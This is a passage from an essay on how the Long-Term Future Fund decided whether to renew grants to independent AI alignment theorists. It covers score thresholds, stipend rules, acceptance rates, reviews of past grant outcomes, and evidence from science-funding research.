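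Zhang and colleagues explain that the fund generally leaned towards making a grant when one manager was very excited and the others were more neutral. They thought one person's excitement was a better sign that a grant could be a hit than mild approval from everyone. This policy suits conceptual work, which often excites one person while several others can't follow it.

The policy fits awkwardly with averaging, however. If the enthusiast gives +5 and two neutral managers give 0, the average is 1.7, below even the fund's lowest usual threshold of 2.0. To follow the policy, either the neutral managers had to raise their scores because a colleague was excited, or the fund had to decide some other way.

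The managers' scores may not have been independent either. The AI Risk Mitigation Fund (ARM Fund), which shares some managers with the LTFF, describes almost the same procedure in *Our grantmaking process*. Its other managers read the principal investigator's assessment as well as the application before they add their scores. This saves time, but a second score may then do little more than repeat the first, like the reference from someone who had only read the update. If the LTFF worked the same way, a theorist mainly needed to convince the principal investigator.

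Votes are hardest to interpret when no manager believed in the idea and, as Zhang said, the managers differed over how much a good record or an endorsement should count. Hubinger's tenure argument and Habryka's reasons for renewing Turner's grants would both justify a high score. A manager who cares only about the present project would give the same application a low score.

Zhang described students and recent graduates who asked for money to do independent research that the fund's managers didn't find compelling, including some whose well-known mentors were excited about it. He thought the typical application of this kind would score slightly below 2.5 but just above 2.0. A respected mentor's support could therefore bring a beginner close to the bar, and approval would then depend on the fund's finances.

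It seems right to give a good record a lot of weight at the first renewal and less at each later one, unless the researcher keeps adding to it. If the weight never dropped, the fund could keep paying for years because of work it stopped learning from long ago.

### Choosing between yes and no

The simplest outcome is another grant of the same kind. Logan Smith, for example, received $40,000 every six months for two years. Grants this short let the fund stop early, but a theorist who lives on them has to make a case for renewal twice a year.

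A smaller or shorter grant may be better if the evaluator expects to know more soon. In 2020 Charlie Rogers-Smith asked the fund to pay for a year of alignment research with a group at Oxford while he applied for PhD programmes. The fund thought the group's professor, Yarin Gal, could better judge the proposal and might be able to pay for it. It gave Rogers-Smith $7,900 to support him until he could settle this with Gal or find another position. In 2023 it gave somebody else $12,000 for two months' living expenses while they waited to join an American think tank.

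A theorist could use a grant like this to write up an argument that the evaluator can't yet assess. Three months is usually enough for that, though rarely enough to solve anything. The grant could also pay a departing theorist to record what they tried and why it failed, which would help the next person with the same idea.

A funder can also promise a full year's funding but pay it in instalments. In December 2020 Josh Jacobson, who had come through a fellowship for new projects, asked for $106,000 to spend a year researching practical ways to make people more productive and protect them from dangers such as earthquakes. The LTFF and Open Philanthropy shared the cost of his grant. The fellowship's grant committee paid him $53,000 and held back the other half until he had sent a satisfactory progress report after six months. Vollmer explained that they split the payment because the request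 was relatively large and the project's longer-term success was still uncertain.

Vollmer also liked Jacobson's plan because its milestones would produce concrete results quickly. A theorist can't promise that, so "satisfactory" needs a different meaning. Requiring a proof by June would be unwise, but the funder could ask for a written account of one thing the theorist has changed their mind about, and agree to pay the second half if the account passes the test for stated insights. Even then, a theorist who needs the money may choose a question that is sure to yield something within six months. Instalments also give the evaluator a second report to read, so they make most sense for large grants to people the funder doesn't know well.

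Sometimes the funder likes the work but can't or shouldn't pay for all of it. Gleave said the fund occasionally forwarded applications to other funders, with the applicant's permission, but had no organised way to find grantees their next funder. He considered "demo days", at which start-ups present to investors, but wasn't sure there were enough funders to make them worthwhile. Bergal and colleagues counted only two referrals between January 2022 and April 2023, together worth about $501,000, while the fund paid 327 grants itself.

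Funders can also share the cost of a grant. The LTFF offered up to $200,000 for David Krueger's new laboratory at Cambridge, and arranged that if the Survival and Flourishing Fund also decided to fund him, the first $120,000 of its grant would reimburse the LTFF. A theorist with two interested funders could suggest a similar arrangement, which would also make it less likely that both stopped paying in the same month.

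The last option is to refuse renewal. In the September 2023 session, Zhang advised people whom the fund had turned down to carry on in their own time or look for other funding if they still believed in the project. They could also reapply with a substantially stronger application. But a theorist whose renewal is refused loses the income they were living on, and a late answer can do nearly as much damage as a refusal. At the time, the median wait was about one month and the average about two months, so it would have been sensible to apply at least three months before the money ran out.

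### How much to pay

In an appendix to the report by Bergal and colleagues, Parikh explained how managers usually set stipends. They estimated what the applicant would earn for similar work in industry where the applicant planned to live, and took about 70% of that amount. They approved requests close to this figure and considered changing others, though they were more willing to reduce a high request than to raise a low one. The chair and Parikh then reviewed the amount.

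Someone who could earn $120,000 in industry would therefore get about $84,000 a year, or $42,000 for six months. But one guest manager said the fund probably wouldn't pay the full 70% to someone who could earn $300,000, and might match the whole salary of someone who could earn $50,000. When the fund continued its support after a successful first grant, it usually still paid 70%, but sometimes paid more.

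Parikh wanted to pay people fairly without attracting "grifters". Habryka worried more specifically about people applying because they expected little supervision and thought they could get away without much legible progress. This worry applies to conceptual research more than to almost anything else the fund supported. If an evaluator can't easily tell whether a theorist is working, it helps to know that the theorist has taken a 30% pay cut to do the work.

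The discount is a reliable test only if the salary estimate is accurate, though. A theorist with a doctorate in mathematics might earn a high salary in finance, a moderate one in software and a low one at a university, and it isn't obvious which counts as similar work. If the manager guesses $150,000 for someone who could earn $90,000, the 70% rule would pay them $15,000 more than they could earn elsewhere. The estimate may also need revising at each renewal, since three years of research on abstraction could make someone more or less attractive to an employer.

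Zhang said managers disagreed about unusually high requests and about what principle to use in deciding them. Some cared mainly about how much value the fund got for its money. Others considered whether grantees were treated fairly relative to each other, or whether the grantee and the fund's own staff were making similar sacrifices. A graduate student might qualify for far more under the 70% rule than universities normally pay. But if the fund paid only the university rate, the student would get less than an independent researcher whose work was no better.

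Pay also affects whether the theorist gets funded, because the same research is better value at $60,000 than at $90,000. The fund fairly regularly offered applicants less than they had asked for when the lower amount would bring a marginal grant above its funding bar. But many applicants had better-paid alternatives, and a 20% cut could make them take one.

### Applications near the line

The LTFF sometimes published disguised versions of applications close to its funding bar, mainly to show donors what extra money would fund. It changed details and blended applications together, so they aren't real cases, but they are the closest thing to a public record of how it treated applicants who narrowly missed funding.

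In August 2023 Zhang and Parikh arranged their examples by how much the fund would need to raise over six months to afford them. One applicant was a computer scientist with a PhD whom the fund had already paid to learn about machine learning safety, "without substantial results". This person now wanted $85,000 for a year to move into agent foundations. The fund would have needed to raise about $7.5 million to fund this application, a level that corresponded to its old threshold of 2.0. Another applicant, a highly recommended PhD graduate in theoretical computer science, wanted $55,000 for a year to look for new ways in which advanced models fail. The fund would have supported this work even if it had only $100,000.

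Both applicants had doctorates in computer science and wanted to work independently for a year. The first also cost more and wanted to do more abstract work, so we can't attribute the whole difference to the disappointing first grant. But the difference fits Gleave's account of renewals. Without a record at the fund, the first applicant might have looked like a reasonable gamble.

In November 2023 the fund described some applications it had just turned down for lack of money. It rejected a request for $50,000 to spend nine months building lie detectors for language models, even though an earlier, smaller grant to the same person had been fairly successful (but not among the top 5% of the previous year's results). It also rejected a request for $130,000 for a year of independent alignment research, including work on formal ideas about corrigibility, even though the applicant had written several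 well-received posts online.

A Long-Term Future Fund list from November 2024 includes an application for a $60,000 stipend to continue six months of independent research on situational awareness in language models. The applicant had published in major machine learning venues. The list mixes applications that the fund narrowly accepted with ones it narrowly rejected, without identifying which were which. A reader reasonably complained about this, since outsiders can't tell whether the fund accepted this renewal.

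### How the bar moved

The fund's acceptance rate fell by almost half between its last two detailed reports. Both rates include desk rejections, which are applications a fund turns down without a full evaluation.

| Period | Average score needed | Accepted, counting desk rejections | Accepted, leaving them out |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | About 2.5 | 16% | – |
| January 2022 to April 2023 | 2.0, then 2.5 from November 2022 | 37.4% | 50.0% |
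| May 2023 to March 2024 | 2.5, rising to at least 2.9, then lower again | 19.3% | 23.7% |

The fall came from managers turning down many more of the applications they evaluated in full, not from stricter screening at the start. Desk rejections dropped from about 25% of applications in the earlier period to 19% in the later one.

Much of the reason was money. Bergal and colleagues estimated that the higher bar of late 2022 would have excluded 28% of the grants the fund had made earlier that year. The bar rose several more times in 2023 as the fund ran short of money, and peaked around September. By the time Zhang and colleagues published their report in 2024, donations had allowed the fund to lower the bar to roughly its early 2023 level. Applications also rose from 35 a month in late 2021 to 90 a month in early 2023, but Zhang and Parikh thought that their quality had risen too, so an increase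 in weak applications probably doesn't explain the fall.

The 2020 figure comes from the counts in *Reflections on my time on the Long-Term Future Fund*. It suggests that 2022, when money was plentiful, was the unusual year, and that the fund later returned to roughly its earlier selectivity. The comparison is only approximate, because the same kind of count gives an acceptance rate of 30% for March 2022 to March 2023, well below the 37.4% the fund reported for a largely overlapping period.

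None of these rates separates renewals from first applications. If Gleave was right that renewals faced a higher bar, a theorist's chances of renewal may have been lower than the overall rate. They may also have been higher, because the fund had already chosen these applicants once.

The Long-Term Future Fund (LTFF) doesn't seem to have published an acceptance rate for any later period. At the start of 2025 it tried going back to fixed rounds, partly so that it could reset its threshold as available funding changed. A report from EA Funds' Animal Welfare Fund (2025) mentions a two-month pause in processing new grant recommendations across EA Funds that June and July. A theorist whose grant ended that summer could have done excellent work and still gone unpaid until at least August. *Closing the LTFF*, the fund's announcement, doesn't include a final rate, so the next comparable figure will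 probably come from the first quarterly report that EA Funds has promised for the Transformative AI Fund.

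## How reliable these judgements are

To find out how often a fund's decisions were right, somebody has to go back years later and look at what the grantees did, because the acceptance rate doesn't measure this. Few people have tried it for the Long-Term Future Fund (LTFF), so the best evidence on how well grantmakers judge research comes from biology and medicine, where a finished project usually leaves papers and data to examine.

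### A check of 23 early grants

In *2018-2019 Long-Term Future Fund Grantees*, Nuño Sempere (2021) looked up the outcomes of grants the LTFF made in November 2018 and April 2019. The grantees had at least two years to produce something. He sorted 23 grants, worth $803,650, into five groups.

| Outcome | Grants | Money |
|---|---|---|
| More successful than expected | 6 | $178,500 |
| As successful as expected | 5 | $147,250 |
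| Not as successful as hoped | 3 | $80,000 |
| Not successful | 3 | $110,000 |
| Very little information | 6 | $287,900 |

Of the 23 grants, 11 did at least as well as expected, six fell short, and Sempere could find little about the other six. He called this a success rate of 30% to 40%, which seems a little harsh, since 11 of 23 is 48% (though those 11 grants received only 41% of the money). The six he could find little about make a bigger difference, since the success rate would be 48% if they all failed and 74% if they all succeeded. They were also larger than the rest, at about $48,000 each compared with $30,000.

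He left out another five grants, worth $195,000, because of a perceived conflict of interest. If we treat those as unknown too, the success rate could be anywhere from 39% to 79%.

Sempere worked mostly alone. He briefly searched Google, LessWrong and the Effective Altruism Forum for each grantee, aiming for 80% of the value in 20% of the time. He published only two of his individual assessments, because he thought a public mistake could do a grantee disproportionate harm. One covered Robert Miles, whose grant he rated more successful than expected because Miles's audience had grown. The other covered a community centre in Moscow that had received $50,000. Not being Russian, Sempere found the centre difficult to evaluate and relied largely on its organiser, who told him the grant had kept it open until it could support itself. Many evaluators would have to assess a theorist in much the same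 way, by relying on someone who understands the work, often the theorist.

We can't calculate a success rate for theorists from these figures, because the sample also included conferences, videos and community projects. The April 2019 round funded theoretical work by Kunapuli, Srinivasan and Girardo, but the public version of the evaluation doesn't include Sempere's ratings of these grants or show whether they were among those he left out. When readers asked what kinds of grant had done well, he replied that grants to individuals pursuing research mostly had, and that the individuals who hadn't succeeded seemed to have had less well-defined plans. He added that he might be calling those plans vague because he knew they had failed.

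"Expected" is also hard to define for a theorist. Sempere judged each grant by whether it had achieved its stated purpose or something similarly valuable. A video maker who promises ten videos can clearly fail to deliver them, but a theorist who promises to clear up basic confusions can nearly always point to one they have cleared up.

Readers disagreed about whether the results were good. Sempere found them disappointing at first, then wondered if they showed that the fund was taking the right amount of risk. One reader immediately thought that so many successes meant it wasn't taking enough risk. The table can't resolve this disagreement because it counts grants without measuring how much good each one did. Under hits-based giving, a single grant could be worth more than the other 22 combined, and it would still appear as one of the six in the top row.

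Two of Sempere's findings are useful for deciding on renewals. Grantees who had already done the kind of work they applied to do seemed to do significantly better, which supports giving weight to a track record. He was at first inclined to count grantees who seemed to have produced nothing as failures, but when he followed up on some of them, he learned that their work was unpublished, hard to find or hard for an outsider to understand. An evaluator who finds nothing online should therefore email the researcher before drawing any conclusion.

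### Later evaluations

Two years later, Giving What We Can, which advises donors, assessed the LTFF along with five other funders and charity evaluators. *Our 2023 evaluations of evaluators* (2023) reports that this took an average of about ten researcher-days per organisation, including planning and correspondence. The researchers concluded that the LTFF had strong applicants and a good basic process for choosing among them. They recommended the fund to donors, but wanted its managers to keep more and better records of their reasoning.

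That is moderately reassuring about how the fund made decisions, though it doesn't show how the grants turned out. The researchers had limited access to information and no direct expertise in the field. They also found no clear reason to prefer either the LTFF or Longview's Longtermism Fund, so they split their own fund's money equally between the two.

In *Review of past grants*, a critic looked for individual grants that had failed. The main example was a $100,000 grant in July 2022 for a video game about the "stop button problem", the difficulty of getting an AI to accept shutdown. Almost two years later, the critic could find no sign of the game. The fund manager who had evaluated the application replied that the lack of good results made the grant bad in retrospect, though the developer might still publish something. The manager wouldn't make the same grant today, partly because money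 was unusually plentiful in 2022. But most early software projects produce nothing, so even a good evaluator would have some failures like this.

The critic also objected to grants for independent researchers who hadn't yet published a paper. By that standard, Kosoy's 2020 grant would have looked like a failure in 2022, because the main papers on her theory didn't start to appear until 2024. A theorist who had published three papers on an unimportant question would also meet the standard.

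The LTFF already had some of the material for a proper evaluation in its grantees' progress reports. Someone from the fund said in the discussion that these were due every six months. One reader suggested sending grantees a form with their original goals and asking how well they had met them, with random audits to discourage dishonest answers. Another reader doubted that anyone could set up the incentives well enough to trust the answers, and preferred outside checks, even very cursory ones.

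A third reader proposed spending about 2% of the grant money on an external evaluator. For the LTFF, 2% of everything it ever gave would have been about $700,000, which would pay for about 27 reviews like the one of alignment agendas it commissioned for $26,000. That seems a reasonable expense, since the fund's managers often couldn't tell whether a theorist was making progress.

EA Funds once considered two kinds of evaluation: a private one to help its managers make better decisions, and another to tell donors about its track record, especially its biggest successes. It needed more staff to do either. In the September 2023 question session, Zhang wrote that a competent group of funders would have "careful retroactive evaluations", then added, "But we aren't very competent." The LTFF doesn't seem to have published a systematic review of its outcomes before it closed.

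### A funder's list of its own successes

The closest thing to a verdict from inside the fund is a sentence in *Reflections on my time on the Long-Term Future Fund*. Bergal thought that a number of grants had been "great" and named seven that stood out:

- Manifold Markets, a prediction market
- AXRP, Filan's podcast
- Robert Miles
- the Existential-Risk Persuasion Tournament, a forecasting project
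- David Krueger
- Vanessa Kosoy
- SERI MATS

Of the people on Bergal's list, Kosoy most clearly does conceptual alignment research, but Bergal didn't explain what Kosoy had done to earn a place there. If she relied on the researchers whose opinions had persuaded Habryka, the list repeats the evidence behind the original grant.

A funder that awarded hundreds of grants by lottery could still name seven it was pleased with. Bergal's list would be stronger evidence if she had named the seven in advance or had also listed the grants that disappointed her. She had come close to naming Wentworth in advance, by counting his late-2021 grant among those that looked most exciting beforehand. He isn't on the 2023 list, but she was only giving examples, so his absence doesn't mean his work had disappointed her.

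Zhang's comparison of the LTFF with other funders has the same weakness. He guessed that the LTFF made noticeably better grants than the Survival and Flourishing Fund. He thought some of that fund's grants were rather bad and that it didn't have enough big successes to make up for them. He also pointed out that other funders had given the LTFF money to distribute, while the LTFF, as far as he knew, had never given them any. But he conceded that this would also be true if the LTFF's managers were just more power-hungry or less humble.

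### What studies of science funding found

Large science funders have run similar decisions thousands of times, so researchers have been able to study them properly.

Two experts reading the same proposal may reach different conclusions. In *Low Agreement Among Reviewers Evaluating the Same NIH Grant Applications*, Pier, Brauer and colleagues (2018) recreated the review process of the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) and had 43 reviewers assess 25 real applications. On average, two ratings of the same application were no more alike than two ratings of different applications, so the outcome seemed to depend more on the reviewer than on the proposal. Reviewers also disagreed about how many strengths and weaknesses an application had.

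That result is less damning than it sounds, because the NIH had eventually funded all 25 applications, 16 of them at the first attempt. Reviewers might agree that a proposal is terrible and still disagree about which of two good ones is better. In *When Zero May Not Be Zero*, Erosheva, Martinková and Lee (2021) used real reviews of the full range of proposals and found that agreement often appears to vanish when you look only at the best ones.

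This is only partly reassuring for a theorist, because few renewal proposals are terrible. The fund has already chosen these applicants once, so many of their proposals will fall in the range where reviewers disagree most.

Adding reviewers helps, and we can estimate how much. If the correlation between two reviewers' ratings is *r*, the average of *k* reviewers has a reliability of

*kr* / (1 + (*k* − 1)*r*)

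where 0 means that the ratings are pure noise and 1 means that a new set of reviewers would give the same average. Suppose *r* is 0.2, a figure chosen only for illustration. Three reviewers, about as many as the LTFF used for an application near the bar, would then have a reliability of 0.43. It would take 16 to reach 0.8, and it is doubtful whether 16 people could assess Kosoy's mathematics at all.

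Reviewers' scores can be highly reliable and still be wrong, because the reviewers may all share a mistake. To find out whether they are right, we need to compare their scores with what happened later.

In *Big Names or Big Ideas*, Danielle Li and Leila Agha (2015) compared reviewers' scores with later results for more than 130,000 grants that the NIH funded between 1980 and 2008. When a funded proposal's score was one standard deviation worse, the resulting research had 15% fewer citations, 7% fewer publications and 14% fewer patents. Li and Agha adjusted for the applicants' earlier publications, previous grants and institutions, so the reviewers were apparently noticing something in the proposals that a list of past achievements would miss.

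This is the best argument from science funding for the inside view, but the result is an average over a huge number of grants, and scores may be much less useful for close decisions. In *NIH Peer Review Percentile Scores Are Poorly Predictive of Grant Productivity*, Fang, Bowen and Casadevall (2016) reanalysed the data and found that, among proposals scoring in the top 20%, the scores were poor at separating the more productive projects from the less productive.

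Both findings probably apply to theorists in a weaker form. A biologist's proposal usually includes preliminary data, and reviewers know what a successful experiment would look like. A proposal about corrigibility may contain only a definition that the researcher hopes will prove useful. The outcome measures don't transfer well either, because a theory of agents that few people understand won't be cited much, whether it is right or wrong. Anyone repeating Li and Agha's study with alignment theorists would first have to decide what counts as success, and the sample would be tiny.

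### Longer grants

The most relevant study for renewals is *Incentives and Creativity*, by Pierre Azoulay, Joshua Graff Zivin and Gustavo Manso (2011). They compared 73 biologists supported by the Howard Hughes Medical Institute (HHMI) with 393 who had won prestigious early-career prizes and depended on ordinary funding, mainly from the NIH. HHMI funds people and lets them change direction, while the NIH mostly funds specific projects. HHMI appointments lasted five years, the first review was fairly lenient, and researchers who weren't renewed lost their funding gradually over two years.

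The HHMI biologists published 39% more papers than we would expect from the comparison group, and 96% more papers that ranked in the top 1% by citations. They also published 35% more papers that were cited less than their least-cited work from before their appointment. This is roughly what you would hope to see if security encourages people to try harder problems.

The study wasn't randomised. HHMI looks for creative scientists and gives them more money, so some of the difference may come from selection or budget. Azoulay and his co-authors adjusted for the scientists' earlier records, but they couldn't rule out that HHMI had noticed promise not visible in publications.

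Still, NIH grants typically last three to five years, so a theorist on a twelve-month stipend has less security than even the biologists in the comparison group. A biologist who loses a grant may also still have a university job, and can spread risk over several projects in the laboratory. A solo theorist usually has one main project and lives on the grant. If insecurity discourages biologists from taking risks, it should discourage theorists at least as much.

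But HHMI chose people who had already done excellent work, so the study doesn't support giving beginners five years of funding. In the earlier invented example, where 20 of 100 new theorists are strong, paying everyone for five years would cost $25 million and bring in $20 million. If the fund instead waited a year and then committed to four more years for the 17 who had both a good update and a good independent reference, that would cost another $3.4 million and bring in about $7.8 million.

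In theory, the fund could do even better by continuing to review those 17 every year and dropping the weak ones. Whether it should do this depends on how much the reviews change the way the strong ones work.

### What renewal does to the research

Suppose a theorist can spend the year on one of two projects. The safe one is to prove a known result under slightly weaker assumptions, which has a 90% chance of working and would be worth $50,000 to the fund. The ambitious one is to find a definition of corrigibility that survives every known counterexample, which has a 10% chance of working and would be worth $2 million. The safe project is worth $45,000 on average, and the ambitious one $200,000.

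If the fund renews only theorists who succeed, the safe question gives a theorist a 90% chance of being paid next year and the ambitious one a 10% chance. The fund could narrow this gap by also renewing people who try the ambitious question and fail honestly, but it would have to renew eight out of nine of them to make the two questions equally safe. It would then be funding nearly everyone who says they are working on something hard, including the people it set up renewals to weed out.

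A funder that judges people by results can't fully reward risk and also stop paying those who are unproductive. It can soften the consequences of failure, as HHMI did by reducing funding gradually. A theorist who knows that a refusal comes with three more months of pay can take a bigger risk, and the fund pays for those months only when it turns someone down.

Wanting a renewal may also lead people to hide failure. A theorist who finds a fatal counterexample in the eleventh month can describe it plainly or write about "promising directions". The LTFF's grant agreements probably didn't encourage candour, because they often allowed the fund to take money back if progress was unsatisfactory. In the discussion of the video game, someone from the fund was nervous about using this power unless both sides had agreed in advance what counted as satisfactory progress, but was more willing to use it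 when a grantee had spent the money on something else. That distinction is sensible, but a grantee wouldn't necessarily learn of it from the agreement.

Some grantees were candid with the fund. They often contacted it about changing a grant's purpose, or about returning money when they felt they had underperformed. The fund thought people with failed projects tended to be overworked rather than lazy. But returning money is easier for people with another job to go to, so these cases are weaker evidence about theorists who depend entirely on grants.

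Writing for the funder is harder to detect. A theorist who has read ten payout reports knows that Habryka likes clear explanations and that Hubinger values research that might help people see how AI models work. Knowing this can improve the research, but it may change only how the theorist describes it. Zhang expected the LTFF's openness to make it easier for applicants to cater to evaluators' preferences, and said the fund accepted this as a drawback of transparency. He thought the Survival and Flourishing Fund handled the problem better by changing its assessors.

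New evaluators can also notice a mistake that a familiar one would repeat each year. But if Pier and colleagues are even partly right about how much depends on the reader, changing the reader makes a theorist's income much less predictable. Suppose 70% of qualified evaluators would support a particular theorist. With one evaluator who never changes their mind, the theorist has a 70% chance of getting four renewals in a row. With a different evaluator each time, the chance is 0.7⁴, or about 24%. The theorist is less likely to go unfunded for years because of one unsympathetic reader, but more likely to have a gap in funding at some point. The Survival and Flourishing Fund reduces this unpredictability by using several assessors in each round. Keeping one assessor from the previous round and replacing the others would be a reasonable compromise.

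Nobody seems to have measured how often alignment theorists choose safer questions or hide failures to get their grants renewed. Many accepted a pay cut to work on something they consider extremely important, so they may respond less to these incentives than the example suggests. But Azoulay and his co-authors found signs that funding terms changed what accomplished biologists worked on, and those biologists presumably cared about their research too.

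### Whether grantmakers have the right experience

In June 2025 the head of an AI policy group that had run out of money and shut down argued on the Effective Altruism Forum that the problem was partly who made the decisions. He looked up the AI safety grantmaking staff of five funders, including the LTFF, Open Philanthropy and the Survival and Flourishing Fund. A few had worked at mainstream charities, for example in fundraising, but he found nobody who had made grants at a traditional foundation.

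He thought this mattered because the grantmakers were unlikely to learn the job by doing it. Someone who funds malaria programmes can see whether malaria rates fall and adjust. He argued that AI governance provides so little feedback that ten years of experience may not make anyone better at choosing grants. The same worry applies at least as strongly to alignment theory.

All five funders had turned his group down or declined to continue supporting it, so he had reason to think poorly of their methods. But he also had relevant experience from five years of helping to run competitions for homelessness funding, in which a programme could earn up to three points for enrolling its clients in health insurance and up to eight for providing the apartments it had promised. He wanted AI safety funders to publish similar criteria and score each application against them. Funders would still be able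 to overrule a score if they wrote down why.

One manager at the Long-Term Future Fund (LTFF) said that no functional fund used formal criteria, and that the LTFF deliberately chose managers with different principles. The first claim is wrong, since many foundations publish scoring rubrics. The second is a better argument against formal criteria. A rubric for conceptual alignment research would need to include whether the problem is worth solving, and Hubinger and a sceptic of agent foundations would score that differently.

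Another grantmaker worried that applicants would try to maximise their scores. For example, an advocacy group scored on meetings with politicians could arrange hundreds of useless ones. The critic replied that the funder could also score the quality of the meetings, and could keep adding criteria until the total reasonably approximated what it wanted. Adding criteria works for apartments and perhaps for meetings, but it is harder to do for a theorist's work. A criterion such as "states a result precisely" would reward the safe question in the example above, and scoring "quality of insight" would still require the judgement that the criteria were meant to replace.

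A modest rubric could still help with renewals. The fund might ask every evaluator to record whether they had read last year's plan, contacted a referee outside the applicant's circle and identified something the applicant had stopped believing. Evaluators couldn't judge from these checks whether the theory is any good, but an applicant would at least know that two evaluators had done the same checks.

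In the comments, Habryka replied that very few competent people wanted to be full-time grantmakers. Funders therefore hired people for perhaps ten hours a week, spent as long assessing their judgement as they would for a full-time employee, and got about a quarter as much work. Part-time grantmakers also tended to leave sooner. Competitive salaries were hard to offer, he added, because people always worried about self-dealing in anything connected to a charity. Another commenter had heard similar things from grantmakers, who saw the shortage as largely unavoidable.

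The critic asked whether funders could hire experienced people from mainstream foundations to examine budgets and performance targets, and leave the technical questions to part-time advisers. This would work for grants to large organisations. But a theorist's budget is mostly a stipend, so there is little to examine, and nearly all the difficulty lies in the technical questions. Still, people from mainstream foundations might be better than the advisers at noticing that all the references came from friends, or that the researcher had dropped one of last year's goals without saying so.

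The shortage of grantmakers has since become more pressing. In May 2026, Luke Muehlhauser wrote in *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers* that dozens of philanthropists hoped to spend tens of billions of dollars on preparing for AI. If even a little of that money goes to theory, people who have never evaluated a theorist will soon be doing so.

Funders could test whether experience improves these judgements before they hire many more people. They could take old applications and progress reports from theorists whose later work is now public, remove the names, and ask experienced foundation staff, alignment researchers and an AI model to decide which grants to renew. Some of the alignment researchers would recognise the work, and people would still argue about which theorists had succeeded. The LTFF collected progress reports for years, so much of the material may already exist,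 though funders would need the grantees' permission to use it.
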